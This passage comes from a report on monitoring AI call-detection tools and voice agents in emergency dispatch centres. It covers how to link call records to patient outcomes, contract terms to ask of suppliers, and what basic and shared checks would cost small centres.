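|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model, its versions and scores, and faults reported by other customers | What happened to the patient |
| Dispatch centre | The recording, the alert and what the dispatcher did | Why the model gave its score |
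| Ambulance service | The patient's condition when the crew arrived | Patients to whom nobody sent a crew |
| Hospital | The diagnosis and whether the patient survived | The call and the alert |

Suppose a detector misses a stroke. The supplier's records show a low score on an ordinary call. The dispatcher remembers a woman who said her husband was "acting drunk". Hospital staff know that he had a stroke but not that software was involved. None of these accounts reveals the error on its own, so someone has to compare them to find it.

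A centre could join its call records to ambulance and hospital findings without sharing recordings. For each call, it would store an incident number, the software version, the score, whether an alert appeared and what the dispatcher sent. The ambulance service would add the crew's finding under the same incident number, and the hospital would answer yes or no for each condition the tool is meant to detect. An analyst at the centre would send the supplier only totals, such as the number of missed strokes by version and by language. Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, so the centre and the hospital would still need an agreement. A hospital will probably agree more readily to give yes-or-no answers than to open its records.

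The company that made the underlying language model may be even further removed from the emergency centre than the supplier is. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that found these companies don't know how customers use their models unless someone downstream tells them. If a voice agent starts mishandling calls after the model changes, the centre may have to tell the supplier, and the supplier tell the model company, before anyone can fix the cause.

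### Terms for a contract

The contract with the supplier is the centre's best chance to get access to evidence that it does not hold. These terms would cover most of what the monitoring methods need:

| Term | What it allows the centre to do | Why a supplier may object |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of updates, and a copy to test | Rerun its regression test set before real callers meet the new version | Urgent security fixes cannot wait |
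| Access to the previous version for 60 days | Go back if the update makes things worse | Running two versions costs money |
| A version number and score logged for every call | Tell whether a fault began with an update | The scores may reveal how the product works |
| Logs in a standard format, kept for at least two years | Match alerts with outcomes that arrive late | Storage and privacy risks |
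| A right to test, including hostile tests, and to share the results | Red-team the product and warn other centres | Bad publicity, and testers may expose security flaws |
| Prompt warning of serious faults found elsewhere | Check for the same fault before it does harm | Other customers may want confidentiality |
| The same duties for the supplier's own suppliers | Learn of changes to the underlying model | A large model company may refuse |

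Some of the objections are reasonable. For a security fix, the supplier could give notice the same day and the centre could test afterwards. A company with 300 customers can't keep a separate version for each, but it can usually keep one old version running for two months. Testers can also give the supplier time to repair a security flaw before they publish it. A supplier's refusal to let a customer test the product at all is harder to justify.

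If a centre can negotiate only two of these terms, it should probably choose the version numbers and the logs. They cost the supplier little, and without them even well-funded investigators may be unable to tell which software handled the call. A centre with more bargaining power should also tie payment to both missed emergencies and false alerts, which New York did not do when it bought gunshot sensors.

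### Whether small centres can afford it

Monitoring takes time that a small centre may not have. The cost is easier to judge with an example, again with invented numbers. A centre takes 40,000 calls a year, half of them on a non-emergency line that a voice agent answers. A basic programme of checks might take this long:

| Check | Work in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI questions in call review | 800 calls at 2 minutes | 27 |
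| Regression test set of 100 calls after each of six updates | 600 calls at 3.5 minutes | 35 |
| Weekly look at downtime, transfers and repeat callers | 52 weeks at 15 minutes | 13 |
| Practice without the AI every three months | Three people for two hours, four times | 24 |
| Total | | 99 |

Basic checks would take about two hours a week. If the agent resolves 30% of its calls, as Monterey County's did in April 2024, and each would have taken a call-taker two minutes, it saves the small centre 200 hours a year, and the checks would use up half of that. On the same assumptions, Monterey County's agent would save nearly 1,200 hours, while most of the checks would take no longer than they do in the small centre. Small centres can fairly complain that the checks use up more of their savings, even if they don't have to pay a statistician as well.

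One small centre cannot do more thorough work. Placing 3,000 new test calls would take about 175 hours, nearly all the time that the agent saves. Even if the centre linked every call to its outcome, it might need years to confirm that a cardiac arrest detector had got worse, because it handles so few arrests.

Ten centres with the same product could split the 3,000 calls and spend under 18 hours each. They could also jointly hire one person who knows how to design the tests. Jensen and colleagues propose sharing the work nationally through an independent clearinghouse. It would evaluate products, supply model contract language, and provide practical templates for places with little capacity of their own. They think it could start within a year if enough organisations backed it. A state 911 office or a group of neighbouring centres could start smaller, with a shared set of test calls.

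Shared tests have limits. Centres set up the same product in different ways, and a regional team may not know that local people call the county hospital by a name it lost in 1985. Each centre would still need to test its own place names, its telephone equipment and the transfer of calls to its own staff. A supplier could also tune its product to a well-known national test, so the shared team would have to keep writing new test calls. If the team missed a fault, every centre that relied on it would miss the fault too.

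Demanding too much monitoring also carries a risk. If a centre gives up a useful translation tool because it lacks the resources to monitor it, callers who speak little English go back to waiting for an interpreter. It makes sense to ask for less monitoring when a call-taker is on the line to correct the tool and the centre can switch it off without leaving anyone waiting. A voice agent that speaks to callers without a call-taker on the line needs more monitoring. A centre that can't find two hours a week to check one, or a neighbouring centre to share the work, should keep a person on that line.
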